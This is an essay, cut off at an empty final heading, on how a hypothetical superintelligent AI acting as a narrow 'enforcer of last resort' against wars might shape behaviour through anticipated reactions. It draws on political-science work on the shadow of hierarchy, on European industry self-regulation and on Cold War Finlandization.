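# The shadow of hierarchy under a global enforcer of last resort

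## What an enforcer of last resort is, and why it may influence what it never touches

An enforcer of last resort is an authority that leaves ordinary decisions to others and steps in only when someone has crossed a defined limit or is about to. Central banks, federal governments and great powers have all played this role. Some writers on artificial intelligence would now give it to a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any person or organization. Its mandate (the set of matters on which it may intervene) would cover only wars and mass-casualty attacks. Governments, firms and individuals would decide everything else.

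Suppose such a system exists and works as its builders intended. A government cancels a large army exercise on its own soil because troops massing near a border look like the start of an invasion. A firm abandons a plant for making fermentation tanks, which brewers and vaccine makers buy but a weapons program could also use. A university laboratory gives up a study, meant to lead to a vaccine, of how a bird influenza virus adapts to mammals. All three plans were lawful, and the AI would have allowed them. It sent no warning and made no threat, but the people in charge considered what it might do and decided that their plans were not worth the risk. The year ends with no war, attack or intervention, and no public trace of the three plans.

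Political scientists have studied adjustments of this kind among ministries, companies and states since the 1930s. Their findings bear on how much freedom a narrow mandate would leave in practice.

### A singleton that stays in the background

The philosopher Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, used the word singleton for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, or even a moral code that its followers enforced on one another everywhere. All of these can solve coordination problems, such as dangerous arms races,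 that a world of independent powers may fail to solve.

Bostrom added that a superintelligent singleton might be nearly undetectable in daily life. It could act "merely as a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions", for example by guaranteeing security or carrying out some other minimal task of government. He warned against picturing it as an enormous bureaucracy. Large human organizations tend to be rigid, micromanage and expand their own powers, and some singletons would share these traits, but others might not. The essay *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* turns a similar idea into a proposal for an AI "narrowly scoped to maintain world peace".

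All of this describes how the machine would behave. Bostrom's remark leaves open how people would behave once they knew about it. By his definition, a singleton could redraw borders and levy taxes. One that confined itself to stopping wars would be using a small part of its power, so a government trying to predict its reactions would have to estimate both what the mandate covers and whether the machine will keep to it. Keeping the machine secret would stop people from adjusting to it, but it would also mean that the machine deterred nobody. It would have to stop every attack physically, and a run of unexplained failed attacks would probably reveal it.

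### Influence without orders

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf gave this sort of influence its usual name, the shadow of hierarchy. The term refers to the effect that a higher authority's possible intervention has on actors who formally decide for themselves. In *Games Real Actors Could Play*, Scharpf (1994) asked why the modern world shows more coordination than community, market and hierarchy plausibly explain. Part of his answer was negotiation inside an existing structure, such as a hierarchical organization.

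In *ガバナンス・ネットワークと｢ヒエラルキーの影｣*, a Japanese study of the concept, Kazama (風間, 2021) traced the phrase "shadow of hierarchy" to a 1993 paper by Scharpf, and the idea to research he and Renate Mayntz did on the German federal ministries in the 1970s. A ministry is formally a chain of command, but Mayntz and Scharpf noticed that its departments often bargained with one another, because government would stall if ministers had to settle every dispute. Either side could appeal to their shared superior. Both had a good idea whom the superior would back, and both knew that only a few disputes could go that far. So they reached agreement with less effort than negotiators without a common superior would have needed, and on terms close to what an order from above would have produced. Scharpf likened the minister's authority to a "fleet in being", a naval term for a fleet that avoids battle and has its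 effect by remaining intact.

He then extended the argument to society at large, where the state stands behind negotiations among private groups. Héritier and Lehmkuhl, in *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance*, use "hierarchy" to mean a government's legislative and executive decisions, and its shadow can be a threat or an inducement. Whether firms comply with a threat depends on how likely they think legislators are to carry it out, and in what way. Börzel (2007), in *European Governance*, described the relation more generally. Where one set of rules dominates another, the dominant rules entitle some actors to step in and correct results, and that prospect alone changes what actors under the subordinate rules try to do. Börzel (2010), in *Governance with/out Government*, treated hierarchy as the capacity to impose decisions by coercion, and argued that many governments are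 too weak to cast a credible shadow.

Kazama reports an objection by the political scientist A. E. Töller that the shadow metaphor presupposes an all-powerful state, able to intervene whenever it needs to. Real governments tend to rely on self-regulation precisely because they lack the capacity to regulate, so their threats carry little weight. Töller thinks pressure from consumers, campaigners and the press explains more than such threats do. The objection is serious for governments but has much less force against a superintelligent enforcer, whose ability to intervene is part of the hypothesis.

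There is a better reason to be cautious about applying the idea to a global enforcer. A minister may overrule a department on almost anything within the ministry, so the shadow falls on matters that the minister could rightfully decide. A narrow mandate is meant to remove that broad authority. The enforcer has no right to intervene outside the mandate, and if everyone believed that and could tell where the mandate ended, they would have no intervention to anticipate beyond it.

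What deference costs when people are less certain is something that Scharpf and Mohr (1994), in *Efficient Self-Coordination in Policy Networks*, help to make precise. They took up a pattern that the political scientist Charles Lindblom had called deferential adjustment, in which a decision maker takes care not to harm another's interests, as the other sees them, and asks for nothing in return. The German departments did something similar. They designed their initiatives in advance so that no other department would object, because the cabinet was generally unwilling to act while departments disagreed. The practice protects everyone from losses. It also shrinks the room for new solutions, and quickly. If policy options lie scattered at random and the actors' preferences have nothing to do with one another, a proposal that suits one actor will suit a second with probability 1/2, and will suit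 everyone in a group of *n* with probability

1/2^(*n*−1).

With ten actors, that is one proposal in 512. The formula concerns many veto holders, but uncertainty about a single enforcer of last resort can narrow a planner's options in the same way. If a planner imagines five unrelated objections that the enforcer might raise and avoids all five, 1/32 of the planner's options survive on the same assumptions, even if the enforcer holds none of the objections. The assumptions are artificial, so the fraction should not be read as a forecast.

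### Why an idle enforcer reveals so little

Carl Friedrich, a political scientist at Harvard, had described the mechanism in 1937 and called it the rule of anticipated reactions. Under this rule, people change their behavior because of what a more powerful actor will probably do, without any order or threat. Friedrich's example was Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior permanent official at the British Foreign Office, who was once asked privately how far public opinion affected foreign policy. Crowe could think of only one case, a dispute over Venezuela, in which it had forced the office to change course, and he concluded that the public had little influence. Friedrich concluded the opposite, because officials discussed almost daily how Parliament and the public would react to a move, and seldom had to reverse themselves since they had usually guessed right.

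He also gave a more serious example. Before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, hesitated to make clear where Britain would stand in a European war because he believed the cabinet would have to resign if it declared itself ready to fight beside France and Russia. The French statesman Raymond Poincaré and others later called this hesitation a major cause of the war. Grey kept quiet because of how he expected the Liberal public to react, without anyone ordering him to.

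Friedrich wrote that if an observer finds even one case of an actor reversing a decision because of some group, that group's influence probably permeates the whole setting. The reversal shows that the actor misjudged the group's reaction, and it suggests that there were many other decisions in which actors anticipated that reaction correctly. An enforcer of last resort may not leave even one such case to observe. It never intervenes if everyone obeys perfectly. It also never intervenes if nobody wanted to start a war in the first place, in which case it has made no difference, or if people have given up half of their lawful research out of caution. The record of interventions is the same in all three situations, so it cannot be used to tell them apart.

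Testimony is of limited help in detecting influence because, as Friedrich observed, constraint nearly always disappears behind apparent consent. The laboratory in the opening example could truthfully attribute its decision to a change of priorities, and its director may even believe that explanation. An absence of complaints is therefore weak evidence that people feel free. Nor does a canceled project prove fear, since projects are canceled for many reasons.

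Researchers usually try to detect this kind of influence by comparing the same people before and after an authority appears or withdraws, or by comparing people within its reach with similar people outside it. Private papers sometimes show what officials expected. A worldwide enforcer would remove much of this evidence. According to Bostrom, a world of many states limits the damage from a bad one because rivals overtake it, some of its people emigrate, and better-run societies serve as models for reform. Outside societies also make it possible to see how much a people has given up, and a global enforcer would leave no society outside its authority. Bostrom thought a good singleton might deliberately maintain a variety of societies and regions to reduce the hazard, but all of them would still live under the same authority.

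### Three effects, and two questions

People respond to the expectation of an enforcer in at least three ways, which call for different judgments. The first is complying with the limit itself, which is the purpose of the arrangement. For example, a state that wants its neighbor's territory doesn't invade because it sees that an invasion would fail. If the limit is a good one, nobody need regret this compliance, even when it is complete.

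Overcompliance means avoiding conduct that a limit permits, to stay well clear of the limit. The canceled exercise, the abandoned factory and the dropped vaccine study are all examples. It curtails activities that the enforcer had no reason to stop and perhaps no wish to discourage. Friedrich's officials mostly anticipated their public's reactions correctly, but people overcomply when they cannot anticipate the enforcer's reactions correctly, or when a mistake would be so serious that they prefer a wide margin.

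Expecting rescue can also have the opposite effect, leading people to take more risks than they otherwise would. Economists call this moral hazard. A government sure that no invasion can succeed may let its civil defense decay, or insult a neighbor it would once have humored. A biotechnology firm may spend less on containment if it thinks the enforcer will catch any dangerous release before it spreads. One actor can show both effects at once, for example by being timid about laboratory research and reckless at the border. Across a whole society, the two effects may offset each other, so that total activity changes little while its composition changes a good deal.

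Any plan to install such an enforcer raises the questions of whether self-government under it would be nominal and whether narrow, predictable rules could prevent that. Autonomy is substantive when people can decide matters outside the dominant power's mandate against its wishes without suffering for it. It is nominal when they have a formal right to decide against those wishes but do not use it or cannot safely use it. Reading the mandate is not enough to tell which kind people have. Börzel noted in her 2010 paper that when power is unequal enough, refusal can have such severe consequences that dealings between formal equals become largely hierarchical. No inequality on record comes close to the one between a superintelligent enforcer and everyone else.

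The worry and the case for hope on the second question both rest on the fact that people react to what they expect. If a government can work out beforehand that its exercise is permitted, and has good grounds to believe that the enforcer will stay within its mandate, it will expect no reaction and can hold the exercise. Much therefore depends on whether anyone can define the limits of "war" or "mass-casualty attack" clearly enough for planners to apply them to their own cases in advance, and on what would persuade planners that an enforcer able to ignore those limits never will.

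## European industries that regulated themselves to avoid legislation

The European Commission drafts the European Union's laws, and companies that expect a law they do not want sometimes try to make it unnecessary by regulating themselves. Two industries did this around 2000 with promises that were not legally binding. The paper industry promised that by 2005 Europe would recycle 56% of the paper and board it consumed. The makers of PVC, a plastic found in pipes, window frames and flooring, promised to recycle 200,000 tonnes of discarded products a year by 2010 and to give up lead stabilizers by 2015.

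*New modes of governance in the shadow of hierarchy* (Héritier and Eckert, 2007) examined why the PVC and paper industries regulated themselves and how well it worked. Both were responding to a threat of legislation. The PVC makers wanted to avoid a new law, while the paper companies were already regulated by law and wanted to keep it from becoming stricter. Pressure from environmental campaigners mattered only in the PVC case.

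Once the industries' promises had averted legislation, the pressure on them eased. The Commission did not monitor either industry strictly or punish shortfalls, and it withheld the official recognition that might have rewarded good performance. Héritier and Eckert describe the remaining shadow as weak, while Héritier and Lehmkuhl, summarizing the same research, write that there was no shadow over implementation at all. In their judgment, this made the PVC industry's self-regulation ineffective. The paper industry did better without government control because the market rewarded it. Mills use waste paper as a raw material, so recycling could make commercial sense.

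Pressure from campaign groups had helped to extract the PVC industry's promise, and the groups could keep monitoring the industry afterwards. But the research found that such monitoring was no substitute for even a weak threat from government in getting the promise carried out. Two cases are limited evidence for this, since the industries differed in their existing laws, their public reputations and the value of their waste. The cases were also unusual. Börzel observed in 2007 that private self-regulation was common within the member states but hardly existed at the European level. Little can therefore be inferred from the two cases about how often a threat of European legislation gets results.

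These cases show that people can adjust to an authority's wishes and keep a good deal of freedom. The companies could not safely ignore their waste, but they could decide how to deal with it, and they knew far more than the officials about the technical problems of recycling. A law might have prescribed a worse method at greater cost. The Commission's own enterprise department preferred to let industry work out how to do it.

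### A contract with gaps

Héritier and Lehmkuhl explain the loss of pressure with principal-agent theory, in which a principal hands a task to a better-informed agent. Here the government is the principal and the industry is the agent. Their contract may be only an informal understanding, and on this view a government enters into one even by merely tolerating what an industry is doing. The contract is incomplete because neither side can foresee every contingency. For example, a promise to recycle so many tonnes a year might not cover what happens if new plastic becomes so cheap that recycling loses money. The parties therefore need further rules for adapting the contract, settling disputes and checking compliance.

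A principal can supervise an agent by inspecting it constantly, relying on third parties to report problems, controlling its budget, setting procedures or threatening new legislation. Héritier and Lehmkuhl expect agents to shirk less when the principal uses more of these instruments, and to escape control more easily when the subject is technically complex. Recycling was technically complex, and the Commission used almost none of these instruments after industry made its promises.

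The Commission was also divided between its environment department, which would have preferred legislation, and its enterprise department, which did not want any. An industry that knows this has reason to discount the threat of legislation. Héritier and Lehmkuhl's review of a wider set of European cases confirmed that conflict among principals weakens their control. A single AI with one settled set of aims would not have this weakness.

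In the Florence Energy Forum, a body for working out common rules for Europe's energy markets, the Commission kept the option of legislating and used it to push participants past deadlocks. The forum produced workable technical guidelines but was less successful at settling disputes over who should gain and who should pay. In the European social dialogue, employers' associations and trade unions negotiate agreements on working conditions, which the Commission and the member states' governments can refuse to endorse. This power has had little practical effect because using it would damage the credibility of the whole dialogue. An enforcer may therefore have little influence even when everyone acknowledges its power, if using that power would damage something it values.

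### How probable a law has to be

Halfteck's *Legislative Threats* (2006) uses ten case studies and game theory to explain how legislators use threats to change behavior without passing laws. Each threat implies a promise to drop the proposed law if the target complies. The threat is probabilistic because no single legislator can guarantee that a bill will pass. Halfteck includes anticipatory threats as well as explicit and implicit ones, which brings the theory close to Friedrich's idea of anticipated reactions.

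A line of algebra shows why probability matters. Suppose that a law would cost a firm *L*, that the firm thinks the law will pass with probability *p*, and that by regulating itself the firm can bring this down to *q*. If the firm cares only about its average costs, it will regulate itself when the price of doing so, *c*, is low enough that

*c* < (*p* − *q*)*L*.

If *L* is €100 million, *p* is 40% and *q* is 10%, the firm will spend up to €30 million. Halving both probabilities lowers that limit to €15 million. This kind of threat works only when good behavior makes the law less likely. If the law is coming whatever the firm does, *p* equals *q* and the firm has no reason to pay to avert it.

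Firms can also try to make legislation less likely. Research by the political scientist Michael Tomz and two colleagues suggests that companies may go beyond existing rules to persuade citizens, activists and politicians that stricter ones are unnecessary (described in Stanford GSB, 2019). JUUL, an e-cigarette maker, restricted sales of its sweet and fruity flavors in the hope of preventing a broader ban. Such a company has a motive to do just enough to calm its critics. If it succeeds, the threat of legislation fades and so does its reason to continue, much as happened with PVC.

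Firms may not regulate themselves more when the threat of legislation is more certain. Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, modeled an industry that knows neither whether campaigners will provoke a legislative proposal nor whether the proposal will pass. They found that making either step more uncertain could increase self-regulation or reduce it, and took this as a challenge to the conventional view that industry acts only under a strong and credible threat.

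A credible threat to legislate can also fail. Meyer studied an attempt at self-regulation in European intermodal transport, in which the same cargo unit travels by ship, rail and road. Companies found the Commission's threat very credible, and public authorities had fairly high control over the private process, yet the shadow of hierarchy did not bring the desired result. Meyer called the outcome puzzling because the theory's main conditions seemed to hold. Fear of an authority may give people a reason to agree, but they may still be unable to.

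Halfteck was uneasy about successful legislative threats because a legislator who gets a company to change course by threatening a bill needs no majority for it. There is also nothing for the president to veto and no statute for the courts to review. Halfteck concluded that the long-run damage to constitutional government always outweighs the benefits of such threats. Ten case studies cannot support such a broad conclusion, but the point about procedure is sound and also applies to an enforcer of last resort. A mandate can regulate the enforcer's interventions, and a court or oversight board can examine each one, but there is no intervention to examine when people comply only because they expect one.

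### Too weak to matter, too strong to share

The strongest governments do not necessarily see the most self-regulation, even if threats support it. *Governance without a state* (Börzel and Risse, 2010) discusses the dilemma behind this, and Börzel's own paper of that year explains the incentives. Private actors have little reason to cooperate with a government that cannot impose anything on them. A government that can impose whatever it likes will share decisions with them, and so give up some autonomy, only if it gains something it lacks, such as expertise. A very weak government may also refuse to cooperate, for fear that richer and better-informed companies will capture it. Self-regulation therefore does best under what Börzel calls a medium shadow of hierarchy, and it is found mostly in liberal democracies, even though these need it least.

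The Commission was in this middle position with paper and PVC. It could plausibly threaten a law, but it needed the industries' knowledge of recycling. A superintelligent enforcer would be far beyond the strong end of Börzel's scale. It would probably know more about recycling, vaccines or border defense than the people who work in those fields. The paper companies had their freedom in part because the Commission knew less than they did. People living under a superintelligent enforcer could not count on such ignorance and would have to rely on the enforcer's mandate for their freedom.

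Companies may nevertheless want a government to threaten legislation. A PVC maker that pays for recycling risks losing business to a rival that signs the same promise and ignores it. Börzel (2012) points out in *How Much Statehood Does it Take* that trade associations can seldom punish members that cheat. The prospect of a law that would bind everyone gives each company some assurance that the others will do their part. Some multinational companies even lobby for stricter legislation or help governments enforce it. States that would disarm if they could trust their neighbors to do the same might welcome a global enforcer for a similar reason.

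Private actors sometimes provide public goods even where the state is too weak to threaten them. Börzel and Risse explain this by what they call functional equivalents to the shadow of hierarchy, meaning other pressures that do the same work. Börzel's 2010 paper describes four, with examples mainly from Africa:

- **The shadow of anarchy.** Companies may step in because otherwise nobody will. Multinationals in South Africa invested heavily in fighting HIV/AIDS, which threatened their workforces, although such programs may reach only employees and their families.
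- **An external shadow of hierarchy.** A foreign government can hold a company to account in the country where it has its headquarters, and international organizations can impose standards on places that they help to administer, as in Bosnia.
- **The shadow of the market.** Campaigners can damage a well-known brand. Some firms pass high standards down their supply chains, or press governments to adopt them, partly to keep competitors out.
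- **The shadow of community.** South African mining companies put pressure on one another, because one firm's misconduct can lower share prices across the sector. Local communities have sometimes insisted on rights standards from Chinese companies when African governments did not.

These pressures make it harder to credit an enforcer with a company's good conduct, since the company may be protecting its brand. Börzel argued in 2012 that all four also rely on a functioning state somewhere, if only to regulate the markets in which the brands compete. The pressures can also interfere with one another. An outside authority may weaken community pressure by turning local civic groups into contractors for its own programs, and it may give weak governments an excuse to neglect crime or disease. A global enforcer could similarly weaken the treaties and habits of restraint that now help keep the peace,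 if people came to think them unnecessary.

### Testing the effect on a larger scale

Climate policy has allowed researchers to study the effect of a threat on many more companies. The Clean Power Plan, which the US Environmental Protection Agency introduced under President Obama, would have limited carbon emissions from power plants, but it never went into effect. In *Online Appendix for 'Voluntary Climate Action and Credible Regulatory Threat'*, Hsueh (2019) examined how the plan affected voluntary carbon disclosure by the world's 500 largest companies between 2011 and 2015. The companies could report their emissions to CDP, a nonprofit that surveys them on behalf of investors. Hsueh compared the change in disclosure among American firms with the change among firms based elsewhere, which did not face the same threat.

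ASU News reported in *Contrary to popular belief, corporations often proactively address climate issues* (2025) that American companies became close to 10% more likely to take part than foreign ones. Among American companies, those with a senior officer responsible for climate risks had more than 50% higher odds of taking part. Companies that disclosed also reduced their carbon emissions intensity on average. The comparison with foreign firms makes this better evidence than a before-and-after count, though other American climate initiatives of the period may explain part of the difference. Answering a questionnaire is also much easier than closing a power plant. Hsueh studied the arrival of one threat, so the result does not show that a stronger threat would have achieved more.

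*Climate Regulation and Emissions Abatement* provides evidence on that point. It used companies' answers to the same survey to measure how they expected climate regulation to develop. Those beliefs strongly affected how much the companies cut their emissions, and both changed strikingly around the announcement of the Paris climate agreement. A model of a single typical firm preparing for a future carbon charge could not reproduce the data, but a two-firm model could when the firms held different beliefs and cared about their relative reputations, and one followed the other's lead. The interaction between firms amplified the effect of regulation. If the same holds under an enforcer of last resort, one cautious laboratory could make its competitors more cautious too, including some that had judged the enforcer correctly.

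The Clean Power Plan also had a wider effect than the threatened laws on paper and PVC, which covered the same matters as the industries' promises. It applied to power plants and did not require anyone to answer CDP's survey, yet companies outside the power sector also took it as a sign of stricter regulation to come. This was reasonable, because American lawmakers can extend climate rules to almost any industry. The companies expected further use of a broad authority, so their response does not show how people would treat an enforcer with a narrow authority and no right to exceed it.

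## Finland beside the Soviet Union, 1944 to 1991

The Soviet Union's formal claim on Finland during the Cold War was narrow. A 1948 treaty obliged Finland to help stop a German attack and barred each country from interfering in the other's internal affairs. Yet by the 1970s, Finnish parties were considering Moscow's likely reaction when they chose coalition partners, as were publishers when they turned down books and schools when they taught history. This is usually called Finlandization, in which a small state adjusts its policy and public life to a powerful neighbor's expected wishes while staying formally independent. West German conservatives popularized the word around 1970 to warn against Chancellor Willy Brandt's policy of better relations with the Eastern bloc, and many Finns still find the term painful.

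### A treaty about a German attack

Finland fought the Soviet Union twice during the Second World War, first after the Soviet invasion of 1939 and then, from 1941, on Germany's side. It lost territory but escaped occupation. After the armistice of 1944, a Soviet-dominated Allied commission supervised the country for three years. Early in 1948 Moscow asked for a treaty nearly identical to those it had forced on some East European states. President Juho Kusti Paasikivi, a conservative, thought Finland had to respect Soviet security interests, but he obtained significant changes to the treaty, according to the US Library of Congress's Country Studies.

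Article 1 of the treaty applied only if Germany or one of its allies attacked Finland, or attacked the Soviet Union through Finland. Finland would then fight, with Soviet help if necessary. The help was not automatic, because Article 2 required the two governments to confer once they had established that there was a threat of such an attack. The preamble recognized Finland's wish to remain outside the conflicts of the great powers. By contrast, the East European treaties required aid against any aggressor and consultation on important international questions generally.

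The treaty's articles on friendship and cooperation were much looser than its two precise military articles, as Korhonen (1973) noted in *Treaty of Friendship, Cooperation and Mutual Assistance*. Korhonen, a senior official in the Finnish foreign ministry, thought one of the loose articles too indefinite to guide practice. Few people had paid these articles any attention in 1948, but they became more important in practice as the danger of a German attack receded. Korhonen welcomed this as a sign of good relations, but it also made Finland's obligations depend on the meaning of "friendship". If the two sides disagreed about that, no court could rule on the question and no police could enforce the ruling, as Paasikivi had once remarked.

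Finnish journalists also had some legal reasons for caution. The 1947 peace treaty prohibited anti-Soviet propaganda, and a 1948 change to the criminal law allowed up to two years in prison for slandering a foreign state, if the president chose to press charges. The state did not censor the press, though.

### How the adjustment spread

In the parliamentary election of 1958, a communist-led alliance won more seats than any other group. The other parties formed a coalition without it and gave posts to Social Democrats whom Moscow disliked. The Soviet government recalled its ambassador, attacked the coalition in the press and imposed economic reprisals. Urho Kekkonen, who had succeeded Paasikivi as president two years earlier, then pulled his Agrarian party out, and the coalition collapsed. The treaty gave Moscow no say over Finnish cabinets. Arter (2022), in *From Finlandisation and post-Finlandisation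 to the end of Finlandisation?*, regards the pressure as a breach of Article 6, which banned interference.

In *"Finlandization" in Action*, a study for the CIA, Ekedahl (1972) concluded that the crisis gave Moscow a veto in practice over Finnish governments, and that the Finns had since chosen not to test it. The Social Democrats stayed out of office until 1966, when Moscow accepted their return in exchange for places in government for the communists. Voters swung clearly to the right in 1970, but the Soviets signaled that they would dislike any change in the coalition, and the same parties formed the next government.

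The Soviet Union invoked the military part of the treaty only once. On October 30, 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, it sent Finland a note asking for consultations under Article 2. Many Finns feared that Soviet troops would follow. Kekkonen flew to Novosibirsk to see the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who dropped the request. A presidential election was less than three months away. Kekkonen's main opponent withdrew, and Kekkonen won.

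Historians still disagree about why Moscow sent the note. *Cold War Finnish News Journalism* (Kortti, 2022) reports that most believe it was meant to keep Kekkonen in office, though there is no clear evidence of the motive. Some argue that Kekkonen himself asked for it. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Holmila and Ahonen, 2022) traces this theory chiefly to the historian Hannu Rautkallio, whom Kekkonen's biographer Juhani Suomi opposes. Whatever the note's origin, Kekkonen concluded from it that the Soviets needed continual reassurance.

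Finland stayed officially silent when Soviet forces invaded Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan. In 1963 a leading Helsinki publisher released Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's prison camp novel *One Day in the Life of Ivan Denisovich*, but in the 1970s it decided against a Finnish translation of *The Gulag Archipelago*, his history of the Soviet camps. The treaty had not changed between the two decisions, though the comparison is not exact because the later book was a much broader indictment of the Soviet system.

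In 1973 parliament set the constitution aside and extended Kekkonen's term by four years without an election. Finland wanted a free-trade agreement with the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, and Arter writes that Moscow would accept it only if Kekkonen stayed in office as a personal guarantee. That year Kekkonen also said that Finland could have avoided the war of 1939 by accepting a similar treaty when the Soviets first offered one in 1938. It gradually became taboo to say publicly that the Soviet Union had started that war. Schoolbooks changed to match, and pupils learned that Finnish independence in 1917 had been a gift from Lenin.

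### Guessing what Moscow wanted

Much of this happened without instructions. Finnish politicians studied *Pravda* and *Izvestia*, the main Soviet newspapers, for hints of what the Kremlin wanted. Ekedahl thought the Finns had stopped asking what the Soviets would do in a given case and had come to accept a high level of Soviet influence as inevitable.

Officials applied the same caution to minor matters. In 1958 Kari Suomalainen, cartoonist of the newspaper *Helsingin Sanomat*, drew the countries of Eastern Europe as barge haulers on the Volga, with Khrushchev shouting at Western leaders that they were the imperialists. The organizers of a cartoon contest planned to hang an enlargement opposite the United Nations headquarters in New York. Finland's foreign minister, then in New York, wrote home urging the prime minister to have the newspaper's editor keep the cartoon from being displayed.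 He argued that press freedom was precious but that the country's freedom mattered more.

The Soviet embassy read the Finnish press closely and complained to the foreign ministry, so a newspaper that went too far soon found out. An editor who dropped a harmless article heard nothing, and so could not learn that dropping it had been unnecessary. People who are corrected only when they are too bold, and never when they are too cautious, are likely to become more cautious over time, even if nobody above them becomes stricter.

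Soviet officials also disagreed among themselves. In 1979 the National Coalition, the main center-right party, won its best result up to then. One of the two leading figures at the Soviet embassy would apparently have accepted the party in government, but the other, the ambassador, had probably written a *Pravda* article against it. The party stayed in opposition for what politicians called "general reasons", a euphemism for disapproval in high places. A cautious politician facing a divided embassy would naturally defer to its stricter side, and so give up more than Soviet policy as a whole required.

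The caution spread to people with no role in foreign policy. Kortti gives the example of Finnish companies that profited from Soviet trade and refused in the early 1970s to advertise in *Uusi Suomi*, a right-wing newspaper. The companies had published nothing about the Soviet Union themselves but were avoiding association with people who might.

### Playing the Moscow card

Some of those who claimed to know what Moscow would dislike had their own reasons. Arter uses the historian Esko Salminen's distinction between passive self-censorship, which comes from real worry about Soviet reprisals, and active self-censorship, which people practice for political advantage. Finnish politicians called the corresponding weapon the Moscow card. Persuading others that a rival was "untrustworthy in foreign policy terms" might end the rival's career.

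Kekkonen used Finland's relationship with Moscow to his political advantage better than anyone else. Paasikivi had wanted the Finns to understand why the country had to be careful, and accepted that some would disagree. Kekkonen wanted them to support his policy, and treated support as a test of patriotism. Holmila and Ahonen describe how he made himself the embodiment of good relations with Moscow. The Soviets backed him because he was responsive to them, and their backing led many Finns to support him too. Each year without a crisis then seemed to confirm that the country could not manage without him. When a minority in parliament defended the voters' right to a presidential election in 1973, supporters of extending Kekkonen's term without one portrayed that minority as the extreme right.

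Politicians, business leaders, journalists and academics followed Kekkonen's example and competed for recognition from the president and from Moscow. Yuri Deryabin, a Soviet diplomat in Helsinki, later wrote that the Finnish elite knew how Moscow divided politicians into friends and enemies, and exploited the division unscrupulously. Before the presidential election of 1982, the chairman of the Center Party (the renamed Agrarians) talked with the Soviets about trade deals that would have helped his party's candidate. When this came to light years later, a parliamentary committee quickly rejected charges of treason. All the major parties had sought to benefit from their Soviet contacts, and a prosecution would have set an awkward precedent.

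An enforcer of last resort could have the same effect without wanting it. A minister who opposed a rival's vaccine laboratory could warn that the enforcer might mistake it for a weapons program. Even a false warning could work if it were hard to disprove. The Soviet government had little reason to contradict Finns who exaggerated its demands, because it gained when they did. An enforcer with no such interest could publicly correct false claims about its intentions, but it would then have to do so reliably, because people might take its silence about any one claim as confirmation.

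### The limits that nobody tested

Holmila and Ahonen argue that the Finns themselves were mostly responsible for the restrictions on Finnish sovereignty, which Western critics usually blamed on the Soviet Union. Finland seldom tested how much the Soviets would tolerate, and when it did set limits, the Soviets retreated.

Between 1949 and 1951, for example, Paasikivi kept a Social Democratic minority government in office despite Moscow's constant criticism. The Soviets pressed for joint military exercises in 1974 and 1978, and the Finns refused both times. Much depended on who was in charge. Lauri Sutela, the commander of the armed forces, sometimes withheld information from Kekkonen because he feared the president would give way. Sutela's predecessor had offered the Soviets a more flexible reading of the treaty in return for their support. Kekkonen had dismissed him, ostensibly for going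 behind the president's back.

A dispute over publishing Paasikivi's diaries supports the argument outside defense. The diaries were full of bitter remarks about the Soviet Union, and when they were due to appear in 1985, the Soviet ambassador and Finland's president, Mauno Koivisto, tried to stop publication. The diaries came out anyway, and although the Soviets protested, nothing further happened.

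These cases do not prove that Finland could safely have refused everything Moscow asked. Finland refused most firmly in defense, where the treaty defined its obligations precisely and did not require joint exercises in peacetime. In a dispute over friendship, the Finns had less treaty language to cite. Soviet pressure was also sometimes real. Kekkonen did not invent the reprisals of 1958, and in 1970 Moscow kept Finland out of a planned Nordic economic community despite his best efforts.

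Holmila and Ahonen are less convincing when they judge what would have followed from particular refusals that Finland never made. To win Soviet acceptance of its free-trade agreement with Western Europe, Finland also signed one with Comecon, the Soviet bloc's economic organization. They think that little would have happened if Finland had not signed the Comecon agreement. They may be right, but Soviet records from the period remain closed to researchers, so nobody can check what Moscow would have done. Finnish leaders knew even less at the time, and a wrong guess could have done the country far more harm than an unnecessary trade agreement.

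Their argument is much stronger for schools, publishing and party careers, partly because of the timing. Ekedahl judged in 1972 that a punitive Soviet invasion had become steadily less likely since the first postwar years. The Soviet share of Finnish exports had fallen from about 18% to about 12% since 1960. Yet the adjustment was at its worst in the 1970s, when it should have eased if it had simply followed the Soviet threat.

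Earlier editors had been bolder. Eljas Erkko, who ran *Helsingin Sanomat* and the company behind the Finnish *Reader's Digest*, told American colleagues in the 1950s that he tried to take anti-communist material up to the danger line but not over it, and that he relied more on instinct than on brains. Kortti argues that the Finnish media were, if anything, Americanized before the late 1960s.

### What Finland gained by its caution

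Finland kept its market economy and its multiparty elections, apart from the presidential election that parliament canceled. The communists often won about a fifth of the vote and sat in several cabinets, but after 1948 the other parties kept them away from internal security and defense. The Soviets gave up their naval base at Porkkala, near Helsinki, in 1955 and had no troops in the country after that. More than 70% of Finland's trade was with noncommunist countries, according to Country Studies, and the Finns used the proceeds to build a welfare state on the Nordic model. People in Eastern Europe had good reason to envy them, and some saw Finlandization as a goal.

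Defenders of the policy also answered the charge of moral cowardice, arguing that a Finnish protest would not have helped the Hungarians or the Czechs, since the West was not going to fight for them either. Others used "Finlandization" as an insult, but Kekkonen embraced the word. In 1977 he said that if it meant political compromise with the Soviet Union, then Finland's whole postwar foreign policy had been Finlandized, and the Finns were satisfied with the results.

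Max Jakobson, a Finnish diplomat and historian, often observed that ordinary people remained fairly immune to Soviet influence. They watched Western films, bought Western goods and dreamed of holidays in the West. The Finnish *Donald Duck* magazine, which began in 1951, soon had the highest circulation per capita of any Disney comic in the world. Official speeches about eternal friendship with the Soviets bored most people. But a shopkeeper could ignore them much more easily than someone who hoped to join the cabinet or teach Soviet economics. The economist Tauno Tiusanen caused offense by describing the dire state of the Soviet economy, and was among those who felt it best to leave the country.

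The damage to public life reached ordinary people too. They could vote for the National Coalition but had little prospect of seeing it govern, and their children learned a distorted history. Holmila and Ahonen consider the foreign policy a qualified success and the domestic practices a disaster. The distinction is useful, although Kekkonen would have rejected it, since he presented the domestic discipline as necessary for Soviet trust. Paasikivi's years in office suggest that so much discipline was unnecessary, since he had secured the treaty and the return of the naval base without demanding that everyone agree with him.

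### Giving in order to preserve

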